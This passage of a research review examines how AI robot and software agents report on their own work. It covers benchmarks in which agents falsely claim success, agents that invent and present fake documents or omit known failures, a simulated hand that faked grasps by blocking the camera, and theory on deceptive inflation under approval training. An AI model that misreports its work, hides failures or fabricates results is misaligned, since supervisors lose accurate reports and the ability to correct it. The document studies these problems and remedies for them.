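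Bai and colleagues also ran five of the tasks on a real arm, for a total of 650 episodes. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of them and Codex in 56.9%, compared with 80.0% and 75.4% for the same tasks in simulation. They report false-claim rates only for the simulated episodes. For the real robot, they describe one case, in which Claude Code had to set up a row of dominoes to topple in a chain. It ran a program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then wrongly declared the task complete.

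*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less help. The agent controls a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks. It has no depth images or software that finds objects, so it must pick out points in the camera images and work out from them where things are. To finish, it calls "done" with a written report and a true-or-false field for whether the task succeeded. Its instructions are to make this call when the task is complete or when it cannot continue. As in RUIBench, a hidden program determines the real outcome.

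Lyu and colleagues tested nine configurations, each a combination of a model and a *harness*, the software that passes images and tool results to the model. Every configuration attempted every task three times, which makes 75 attempts per configuration and 675 in total. They break down the claims of the three strongest:

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
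|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| – robot claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| – robot claimed success | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| – robot admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| – no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra admitted most of its failures. Claude Opus 5's percentages make it look better than it was, because many of its failed attempts hit a limit on tool calls or time before it could make any claim. When it did give a verdict on a failed attempt, it claimed success in 13 of 27 cases with one harness and 11 of 23 with the other, nearly half in both. Claude Sonnet 5, another model in the benchmark, is almost impossible to judge for the same reason, since 70 of its 75 attempts ended without a claim.

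### The percentage a supervisor needs

The figures of 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% are the shares of failed attempts that the robot claimed as successes. They are useful to a developer who knows which attempts failed. A supervisor who receives a report of success needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is measured by the share of success claims that are false.

In *CodeActionBench*, 3 of GPT-6 Astra's 57 success claims were false, or 5.3%, although it claimed success in 15.0% of its failures. In the benchmark's own harness, 13 of Claude Opus 5's 49 success claims were false, or 26.5%. In Claude Code, 11 of the same model's 41 success claims were false, or 26.8%. It also had 41 failures there, so it claimed success in the same percentage of its failures.

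In general, let *s* be the share of episodes that succeed, *c* the share of successes that the robot claims, and *f* the share of failures that it claims as successes. Then:

share of success claims that are false = (1 − *s*) × *f* / [*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *f*]

Because the formula includes the robot's success rate, claims of success can go from trustworthy to nearly worthless as a robot fails more often, even if its reporting habits stay the same. The next table gives both percentages for the three benchmarks. The RUIBench figures are as published, and the VIGIL figures are calculated from its published counts. For VIGIL, the last column covers only reports that contain the word "success".

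| Benchmark and system | Failures claimed as successes | Success claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| CodeActionBench, Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| CodeActionBench, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 70.9% | 21.8% |
| RUIBench, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 82.1% | 26.0% |
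| VIGIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 33% |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.4 | 43% | 66% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 81% |
| VIGIL, InternVL3.5-38B | 8% | 32% |

Claude Opus claimed success in a far larger share of its failed episodes in RUIBench than in CodeActionBench (first column). It also succeeded more often in RUIBench, in 70% of episodes compared with less than half, and the two differences happen to cancel out. The three results in the second column are therefore within a percentage point of one another. In either benchmark, a supervisor who believed every success claim from Claude would have been wrong about one time in four.

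InternVL3.5-38B made false success claims least often (first column of the table), but it also made so few correct ones that about a third of its success claims were false, much the same share as for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The share of a robot's failures that it claims as successes can rise even as the share of its success claims that are false falls. For three of the ways of commanding the arm, Bai and colleagues compared Claude Code issuing one action at a time with Claude Code writing short programs. With programs, its success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.6%, and the share of its failures that it claimed as successes rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. But because it failed less often, the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19, and the share of success claims that were false fell from about 34% to about 22%.

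A false-claim rate measured in simulation may not hold for a real robot. In RUIBench's simulated episodes, Claude Code claimed success in all of its successful episodes and 82.1% of its failed ones. If it did the same on a real robot, where its success rate was 39.4%, about 56% of its success claims would be false. The same calculation gives about 35% for Codex. These figures are hypothetical, and the agents' reporting habits may well change on real hardware. But a supervisor should expect a robot's success claims to become less reliable whenever it moves to work at which it fails more often, even if its reporting habits stay the same.

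### Why do two benchmarks disagree about the same model?

GPT-6 Astra offers the cleanest comparison between RUIBench and CodeActionBench, since both groups ran it in Codex. Its success rates were almost the same, at about 72% and 73%. Yet it claimed 70.9% of its failures as successes in one benchmark and 15.0% in the other, so overall difficulty cannot be the explanation. (The Claude results are harder to compare, because one group used Opus 5.5 and the other Opus 5.)

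Chance alone does not explain the difference between the two figures either. The CodeActionBench figure is based on only 20 failures, and a standard 95% interval for 3 out of 20 runs from about 3% to 38%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 20 failures include repeated attempts at the same tasks, but 70.9% is far above the top of that interval.

An attempt that runs out of tool calls cannot end in a false claim, so tight limits lower the first percentage in the table, more for Claude than for GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out the attempts without a claim raises the percentage from about 30% to nearly 50% for Claude Opus 5, and from 15% (3 of 20) to 18% (3 of 17) for GPT-6 Astra.

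The two groups also define failure differently. In RUIBench, success requires the right final state, no broken task rules and no alarm from a physics check, which flags events such as objects jumping without being touched. An agent can therefore finish with everything in place and still fail, for example by making an illegal move halfway through the Tower of Hanoi. Lyu and colleagues score 21 of their 25 tasks on the final physical state alone, which is usually easier for the agent to judge. These different definitions probably explain some of the difference in results, but they can't explain most of it, because GPT-6 Astra itself, started afresh and given only the task and the final camera images, recognised about 81% of Codex's false claims as failures. Bai and colleagues ran this check on 23 tasks.

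The most likely explanation is the form of the report. An agent in RUIBench can stop either with a call that declares the task done or with one that gives up. In one of the published false claims, Codex had to line up dominoes so that a pendulum would knock them down in a chain. It declared the task done but wrote in its closing message that "one blue domino fell during handling". It may have made that call because giving up seemed the wrong description of a mostly finished job, and the benchmark counted it as a completion claim. In CodeActionBench, the same agent could have stopped in the normal way, set the success field to "false" and mentioned the domino in the report.

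In RUIBench, Bai and colleagues let programs written by the agent use every tool available for single actions except the one for giving up. A program can apparently declare completion in its last line, before the model has seen the result, but giving up takes a separate decision.

VIGIL provides evidence against this explanation too. It also has an explicit "fail" option that is as easy to report as "success", but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly used it. The model filed a report in 243 of the 423 episodes in which it had not achieved the goal, and 225 of those reports were "success". So a model may not admit failure even when it has a convenient way to do so. VIGIL tested older models and gave them much less information, though, and GPT-6 Astra may be better at using the option. Running RUIBench's tasks with CodeActionBench's true-or-false field would be a direct and fairly easy test.

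GPT-6 Astra's success claims were false 5.3% of the time in one benchmark and 21.8% in the other, so for now a supervisor should be wary of any single figure for how often a given model makes false claims. If the form of the report explains even part of that difference, whoever designs the robot's final message has some control over how often its claims are false.

### These scores leave out damage

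All four works measure whether the robot completed its task, but none measures whether it reported harm it caused along the way. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often robots leave accidents out of their reports.

In VIGIL, the kitchen robot that cleared the table and broke a glass would receive full marks, because it achieved the goal and its report of "success" matches that outcome. A robot can also report "unsafe" to flag a safety concern, but VIGIL scores this the same as "fail". If the robot had reported "unsafe" because of the broken glass after clearing the table, VIGIL would have recorded a false report.

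RUIBench comes closest to measuring side effects, because some of its tasks forbid them. One requires the robot to put a particular doll to bed without moving the others. But the rule only determines whether the episode succeeds. If the robot moves another doll and declares the task done, the claim is false whether or not its message mentions the other doll.

Robots do sometimes mention such accidents in the closing message. In another published example of a false claim of success, Codex had to capture a black king with a white knight. It wrote in its closing message that the knight was lying on its side and that a failed wrist rotation had "disturbed two nearby pawns". Codex reported the disturbed pawns, a small accident, without being asked. Bai and colleagues score the call that ended the episode, not the message that came with it, so this disclosure does not affect their numbers. A supervisor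 who received only the status "done" would not have learned about the pawns.

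## Why are the reports wrong, and do better feedback or training correct them?

A robot's report can be wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies. The model that writes the report may never receive the relevant information, or may misread it. It may report the task done without checking again, or leave out a failure even though it has a written record of it. For example, training in honesty won't help a model report a crash if it never received the sound, and adding a microphone won't help if the model already has a record of the crash and doesn't mention it.

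### One model moves the arm and another writes the report

In Gemini Robotics 2, the current Google DeepMind system that Parada describes, the VLM that plans and talks to people is separate from the VLA that moves the arm. In the previous generation, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the VLM gave the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step, such as "put the plate in the dishwasher". The VLA would then move the arm, and the VLM would have to infer from its own inputs whether the plate was in the dishwasher.

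The product page for the older VLM, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, lists text, images and video as inputs. The newer VLM also accepts audio, according to an independent blog post, *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026). Neither list includes joint angles or torques.

Audio helps in the case of the kitchen robot that broke a glass behind the counter. If the robot has a microphone and the developer connects it, the model that writes the report can now receive the sound of the crash. The model still has no direct input for the jolt in the arm. A developer could convert the jolt into text, such as "unexpected force at the elbow, 02:10", but other software would first have to detect it and flag it as worth reporting.

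The VLA is more directly involved in the movement, and Google DeepMind reports that the 1.5 version can explain its thinking in words. A developer could pass those explanations on to the supervisor, but they would mostly cover what the model was trying to do, and it wasn't trying to hit the glass.

Evidence from earlier systems suggests that giving the reporting model more data could improve its reports. Joint and plan data helped RONAR locate failures, and sound helped REFLECT explain them. Parada describes a new Google benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether the VLM refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the safety benchmark for this role also tests how well the model monitors its environment. A robot that does well on these tests may break fewer glasses, but the tests don't measure whether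 its final report mentions the glasses it does break.

### The joint readings outweigh the camera

A model can also have the right evidence and give it too little weight. Most VLAs receive images and *proprioception*, the robot's own readings of its joints and gripper. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when those readings conflict with the camera images.

The researchers tested an existing vision-language-action model (VLA), π0, on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. In each trial, they made the gripper close too early, near the cup but not around it. The gripper reading then suggested that the robot was holding the cup, while the camera showed that it wasn't. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the destination with an empty gripper. In the other four, it went back for the cup.

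They then replaced the joint and gripper readings with zeros, so that the model had to rely on its cameras. The robot went back for the cup in 33 of 50 trials, which supports their explanation. But it carried on without the cup in the other 17, so over-reliance on joint data can't be the only cause. Zeroing the readings also reduced the robot's success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%, though part of that drop may come from feeding zeros to a model that had always received real readings.

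Li and colleagues call this problem *false completion*: the robot behaves as though it has finished, but the images don't show that the goal holds. The robot makes this false claim of success through its behaviour, not in words, and they infer it from the fact that its movements have stopped changing much. False completion still matters for reports, because a VLM that supervises such a VLA receives images of the robot making a placing motion without hesitation and then coming to rest, and has to detect that the cup is missing.

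Their fix keeps the joint readings and strengthens the visual side. Before each short batch of movements, a separate VLM receives the current images and the instruction and describes the stage of the task, for instance, "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm." ReViP takes the VLM's internal representation of that description, compresses it into a list of numbers, and uses the list to compute a scale γ and a shift β. These adjust the VLA's image and language features *P*:

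adjusted *P* = *P* + α(γ ⊙ *P* + β)

Here ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with α = 0 leaving the features unchanged. On tasks in which the robot drops an object, the success rate was 38.6% at α = 0 and 62.4% at a fixed α of 0.5. It fell to 46.8% at a fixed α of 1, so too much correction also hurts performance. Letting the system learn α gave 65.2%.

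To test the fix more widely, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks. In five, the robot drops the object on the way, in two the target swaps places with a similar object, and in one both the target and the destination move. The original π0 succeeded 36% of the time. With a small VLM as observer, the rate rose to 59%, and with a much larger one to 62%. Two other VLMs gave 55% and 57%, so having an observer seems to matter more than which one it is. With the fix, the real arm recovered from a dropped cup in 8 of 10 attempts instead of 4, and from a dropped toy in 7 instead of 3.

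These success rates don't translate directly into rates of false completion. A robot that notices it has dropped the object, tries again and runs out of time is much easier to supervise than one that stops with an empty gripper, but both count as failures.

Robots should not always favour their cameras, either. When RONAR's robot hit a chair outside the camera's view, the joint data were right and the image was uninformative. ReViP's observer is further limited in handling accidents, because Li and colleagues designed it to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the task. It would help a robot that had dropped a plate on the way to the dishwasher, but it is designed to discard details like a broken glass that was never part of the job.

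### The agent doesn't look again

Many false claims occur without a missing sensor or a subtle conflict between sensors. When the coding agents in Bai and colleagues' RUIBench wrongly declared a task complete, they usually had not looked at the scene again first. This was true of 69.7% of Claude Code's false claims and 92.1% of Codex's.

The agents often already had evidence that their claims of success were false. A fresh judge shown only the final images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims as failures, and a larger share of Codex's. A simple safeguard would be to run such a judge before accepting any claim of success. A supervisor would also need to know how often the judge rejects genuine successes, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every false claim.

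Looking again isn't enough by itself, because Claude Code did look before about 30% of its false claims. VIGIL and RUIBench both test whether it helps to tell the agent directly when something has gone wrong.

In VIGIL's standard setup, the robot isn't told whether its actions worked. Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. A real robot could get both from its low-level controller. Neither signal reveals whether the task is done or whether the robot should file a report. They ran their ten main models with and without the signals. The table gives the change for four of them, in percentage points of all episodes.

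| Model | Goal achieved | Achieved and correctly reported | False reports | Ran out of steps without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |

Gemini benefited, getting stuck less, reaching the goal more often and correctly reporting nearly all of the extra successes. GPT-5.4 barely changed, and more than half of its episodes still ended in a false report.

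Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. Its average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8, and, unlike any other model, it ran into blocked paths more often than before. The signals probably made it keep going when it would previously have filed a report after barely trying, but it still rarely reached the goal.

Chen and colleagues describe this as suppressing premature claims without replacing them with correct reports. That is a fair description if the aim is to finish tasks, but the change may help a supervisor more than it suggests. Of the 23 points, 8.5 went to episodes that ran out of steps and 0.9 to correctly reported successes. The other 13.6 or so must be honest reports of failure or episodes that ended after too many invalid moves. An honest report of failure would clearly help a supervisor, and even no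 report is less misleading than a false "success". Even with the signals on, though, about 47% of all episodes ended in a false report.

The signals also slightly increased false reports for four of the ten models, including Qwen3.6-27B in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that models that get further have more opportunities to claim success too soon.

Bai and colleagues gave their agent more specific feedback. After each attempt to grasp or place something, software used the robot's readings and cameras to check whether the action had worked. These checks matched human labels 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements. One version of the software only reported failed actions to the agent, and another also retried them automatically.

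| | Success rate | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Failed actions reported | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The apparent steady progress in the last column is based on only 60 episodes per row. There were 14 false claims in 16 failures without the checks and 13 in 16 with reporting, just one fewer. With retries, the figures fit 15 false claims in 20 failures, which is a lower percentage but a higher number. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections rescued a failed grasp.

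Bai and colleagues conclude that checking actions can't replace checking the task. In their domino example, each domino can pass a placement check even if the gaps are too wide for the chain to topple. Action checks can also miss damage, since every grasp and placement in the kitchen may succeed while the robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter.

A related study, *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), suggests why correct information sometimes has so little effect. Language models received a household task and a written list of the objects in the room, and had to state the goals a robot should pursue. In some cases, the list instead named objects from an unrelated room, and the right response was to produce no plan. For example, the task might be to put soap in a washing machine when the list contained only a table and a plate.

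Most of the 12 models still produced a plan when the task did not match the room. In one simulator, 37.6% of the objects Llama 3.3 70B mentioned in these cases were not in the room, compared with 1.5% when the task and room matched. The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6.0%. Telling the models about their errors and letting them correct themselves left the rates high. The study tests planning, not reporting, and its models are now old. But the models seem to have relied more on the instruction than on an accurate description of the room. A robot also writes its final report in response to an instruction, so reports may contain the same kind of error.

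### The record contains the failure and the report doesn't

In all of these cases, the system may have been mistaken about what had happened. That explanation is harder to believe when a system's own log contains "Dose found: None" and the system then gives a specific dose in its answer.

This example comes from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied software agents that read, search for and download files, not robots. But like a robot's supervisor, the user doesn't see the steps and judges the work by a final report.

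Guo and colleagues define *agentic upward deception* with a function Φ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can judge an agent either by its final report *R* or by the true record of what it did, τ. For a goal *g*, upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

The task appears successful in the report but actually failed. "Upward" refers to a subordinate hiding bad news from a superior.

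The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and built an ordinary problem into each. They then ran 11 models on the tasks and used GPT-5 to judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | Problem not disclosed, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
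| The file was unreadable, but a similarly named one was readable | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

For the similarly named file, the percentage includes only cases in which the agent used the wrong file's contents without saying so. The worst behaviour came when agents were asked to download a document that didn't exist. In 45% of cases on average, they wrote a fake one, saved it under the requested name and presented it as real. Some then analysed the fake as if it were the requested document.

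The judging was lenient, because an agent counted as honest if anything in its answer or in the fake file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it scored 0% in the last row because it labelled them. However, it failed to disclose a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time, even though that was a simpler problem. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

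Guo and colleagues then looked for why the agents failed to disclose problems, using three of the worst models. Many instructions had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Dropping that requirement cut undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Removing the follow-up task after a download had a smaller effect, cutting them by 2.5 to 20 points.

Guo and colleagues also tried telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual. On the file-reading tasks, undisclosed failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. The researchers call the effect of prompting limited, which understates a drop of more than half in two of the three models. But their concern is reasonable, because a supervisor who has given this instruction would still miss between a quarter and half of the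 failures.

In a conference version with the same title, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool whose only purpose is to report failure. With this tool, undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, and from 82.5% to 50.0% when the download didn't exist. They fell much less when a similar file was available (from 52.5% to 45.0%) and when there was no download tool (from 97.5% to 87.5%). A broken reading tool stops the work outright. In the other cases, the agent can carry on with something that resembles the requested result, so perhaps reporting failure seems less appropriate.

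This supports the suspicion that the form of the final report explains part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's false-claim rates in RUIBench and CodeActionBench. It isn't proof, because the two benchmarks involve different agents and different work. But adding a field for problems to the report is one of the easiest changes a robot developer can make.

### Is "deception" the right word?

Guo and colleagues argue that this behaviour goes beyond *hallucination*, the usual term for a model's unsupported statements. In the logs, the agent often registered a blocking failure before it substituted or invented something. It also acted on the substitution, for example by saving a false file. A user who received that file would probably call it deception.

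Their formal definition, however, doesn't mention what the agent registered or why it wrote what it did. A robot that honestly mistakes a closed microwave for an open one and reports success meets the condition Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*), as does every false success claim in VIGIL. Guo and colleagues accept that intent isn't necessary, writing that the behaviour can arise "even without any explicit objective to deceive." They attribute it to training that rewards complete-looking answers and to agents treating error messages as minor glitches.

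The definition is also too narrow for robots, because Φ depends only on the goal and misses lies about anything else. Suppose the kitchen robot's software identified the broken glass and left it out of the report to win approval. The table is clear, so Φ is 1 for both the report and the true record. By this definition the report isn't deceptive, even though the software plainly concealed the glass.

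A log entry such as "Dose found: None" proves that the information reached the model, which rules out a missing sensor, but it doesn't prove that the model left the fact out because of how the reader would react. REFLECT's language model once left a closed fridge out of a summary with no apparent intent to hide it, although the fact was in its input. The required format may also explain an omission, since a multiple-choice answer has no obvious place to say that the file was unreadable.

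Concealment, in the sense used so far, depends on whether the report would have mentioned the glass if breakages didn't affect approval. A researcher could test this by having the system write its final report many times from one stored episode, with the same images, sound labels and logs, under two sets of instructions. In one, breakages count against approval. In the other, the robot's owner records breakages only to replace the items, and they don't affect approval. Both sets must mention breakages, because the mention alone could prompt the system to report them. In a separate run, the researcher would also ask the system directly what fell.

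If the system can't answer the direct question, it has probably misjudged the evidence or never had it. If it can answer but omits the glass from its report equally often under both instructions, the more likely problem is a narrow idea of what belongs in a report. If it omits the glass mainly when breakages reduce approval, "concealment" is a fair description.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with stricter instructions is a partial version of this test. The agents disclosed far more when told to, so they could often use the information. But the instructions changed only the user's request and left what the agent stood to lose the same, so the experiment can't show that approval was the reason agents otherwise disclosed less. VIGIL's data also can't distinguish between two possible causes of a false report. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot that reports success after no progress at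 all may have misjudged the scene, or it may use the report as a default way to end the episode.

A system's own answers about whether it hides things are poor evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers gave language models an abstract description of a situation and asked how they would behave. The correlation between the models' answers and their actual behaviour was only 0.04 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. These questions were about behaviour in general, and a specific past episode may be easier to report on.

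Models can also admit to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models trained to have specific traits, and it also checks for false admissions. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A robot's admissions therefore need checking too, though a supervisor can rule out a false alarm about a glass just by looking behind the counter.

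### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called *confessions* to try to train honesty into the report directly. A confession is a second output, separate from the main answer, in which the model admits to undesirable behaviour (OpenAI, *How confessions can keep language models honest*). eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes the method as a proof of concept.

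During training, the main answer and the confession are scored separately, and the confession's score depends only on whether it is honest. A model that cheats on the task and admits it keeps whatever it earned for the task and also earns the reward for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in without losing anything.

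Barak and colleagues use a calculation to argue that training can favour honest confessions even when a model can fool the judge of its answers. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the trick. Now suppose that a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge. An honest confession still gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model only has to point to the trick, and the judge only has to check what the model points to.

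They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose during training and eventually approached 100%. In one example, the model put false labels in its letter and stated in its confession that it had not met the word counts.

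A confession always lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, with a verdict on each, followed by any uncertainties, safety issues and judgement calls. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on several tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model more likely to state plainly that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, but made little difference when it hadn't misbehaved. Results varied between tests, and those on a test of deliberately poor performance appeared to get worse. On inspection, most of the cases behind that result were borderline, because the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not why it had given them.

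In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained software agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. With GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), training a model to confess might in theory make it worse at its normal work, because both use the same weights. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

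None of this work describes a trial on a robot, and no such trial seems to have been published. Some of it should still apply to robots. For example, the report "A glass fell behind the counter at 02:10" is easy to check, because someone can play ten seconds of sound. The separate reward would also matter more for a robot whose developers train it on approval, since admitting that the glass fell would no longer lower its reward.

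Other parts of the method look harder to apply to robots. Barak and colleagues' judge doesn't need a list of correct answers, but it does need to check the confession against what the model did. In a text task it checks a page of writing, but for a robot it would have to check the sensor record, and it could verify a confession that lists no problems only by searching the whole record. The confession's fixed structure is also a risk. Barak and colleagues admit that a model may answer their questions honestly and still leave out what nobody thought to ask about. If "clear the table" is the only objective listed, the robot has met it even if it damaged the glass. A developer would have to add "damage nothing" as an objective or rely on the robot to mention the glass under safety issues.

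The most serious problem with confessions is that they work best on deliberate misbehavior, which is the least common kind of robot error if the causes described above are any guide. Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess honestly more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. They also hope that a model has an advantage in reporting on itself, because it can draw on its own internal processing of the task. In a two-model robot, the VLM that writes the confession has no access to the internal processing of the VLA that swung the elbow, so however well OpenAI's method trained it, it could confess only to what its cameras and microphone had picked up.

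## How can training on approval reward a report that hides harm?

Confession training rewards honesty separately from the task, whereas ordinary training on approval gives a single reward for everything. An early example from 2017 of how training on approval can go wrong involved no written report.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues described a way to train simulated robots on approval in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and pick the better clip in each pair. Software uses many of these choices to build a *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would approve of any behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get the highest possible score from the reward model. This method is called *reinforcement learning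 from human feedback* (RLHF), and chatbot developers later adopted it.

The method needs little human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. The algorithm relied on the reward model for everything the person didn't watch.

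In another task, the robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Nobody programmed this, and the robot didn't need any concept of a viewer to learn it. When the hand happened to line up with the object, evaluators approved, and the algorithm made that position more likely.

More ratings would not have helped, because a misleading camera angle pushes every evaluator towards the same mistake, and the reward model learns it too. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, while a shared mistake does not. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Someone first had to notice the trick and work out what information the evaluators lacked.

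The hand's position misled people. A robot that writes reports could mislead them with one sentence, or by leaving one out.

### What an episode looks like to the supervisor

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of this problem. Each episode *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), which covers everything the supervisor cares about. In the kitchen, that includes the glass as well as the table. The supervisor receives only an observation *o*, such as a log or a report, and forms a belief *B*(*s′* | *o*), the probability that *s′* is the episode behind that observation. The value of the episode as it looks to the supervisor, written here as *A*(*s*), is the average over everything that might have happened:

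*A*(*s*) = sum over all *s′* of *B*(*s′* | *o*) × *G*(*s′*)

When the supervisor compares two episodes, the one that looks better usually wins:

probability of preferring episode 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*A*₁ − *A*₂)))

The number β measures how consistently the supervisor chooses. At β = 0, the supervisor picks either option with equal probability. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover *A*, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Standard RLHF treats the result as *G*, which trains the robot to look good to the supervisor.

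The supervisor can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, *A*(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

underestimation error = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *A*(*s*))

Lang and colleagues average both errors over the episodes that a policy produces, and then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better to the supervisor.
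- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but its true value is lower.

One example is a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The supervisor reads only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further *r* points.

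If the log ends after the drivers, the supervisor suspects with probability *p* that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried to install CUDA. The episode therefore looks worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*), while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure looks better whenever *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 5, hiding looks better unless the supervisor suspects a hidden failure at least half the time from a log that contains no errors.

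Making the supervisor more suspicious can also make the assistant's work worse. Suppose that installing CUDA fails more than two-thirds of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. The log looks the same whether the assistant stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure, so a very suspicious supervisor will mark it down. Training then leads the assistant to attempt the installation even though it will probably fail, because the failure will at least be visible. This is overjustification, in which the supervisor no longer underestimates the assistant but the assistant does worse work.

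### The theorem and its conditions

Lang and colleagues prove that approval training can go wrong in their model only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. If the policy that looks best to the supervisor is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look equally good, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these problems relative to the truly best one.

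The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best policy, because the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that also looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is truly worse is called overjustification.

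The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest predicted approval. It also assumes that the supervisor chooses according to the formula above. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't, but they consider the assumption optimistic because real feedback is probably at least as flawed. In a small example they construct, no pattern of choices by the supervisor would lead to the best policy, because two outcomes of different value look identical.

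The theorem doesn't estimate how common or serious either problem is, and it doesn't apply if the truly best policy also looks best. Deceptive inflation, like upward deception as Guo and colleagues define it, doesn't require intent, but only deceptive inflation covers the case of the broken glass.

### Does a written report fit the theory?

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes a case they mention briefly, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they aren't. A self-report is also an action that directly determines what the supervisor observes, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it.

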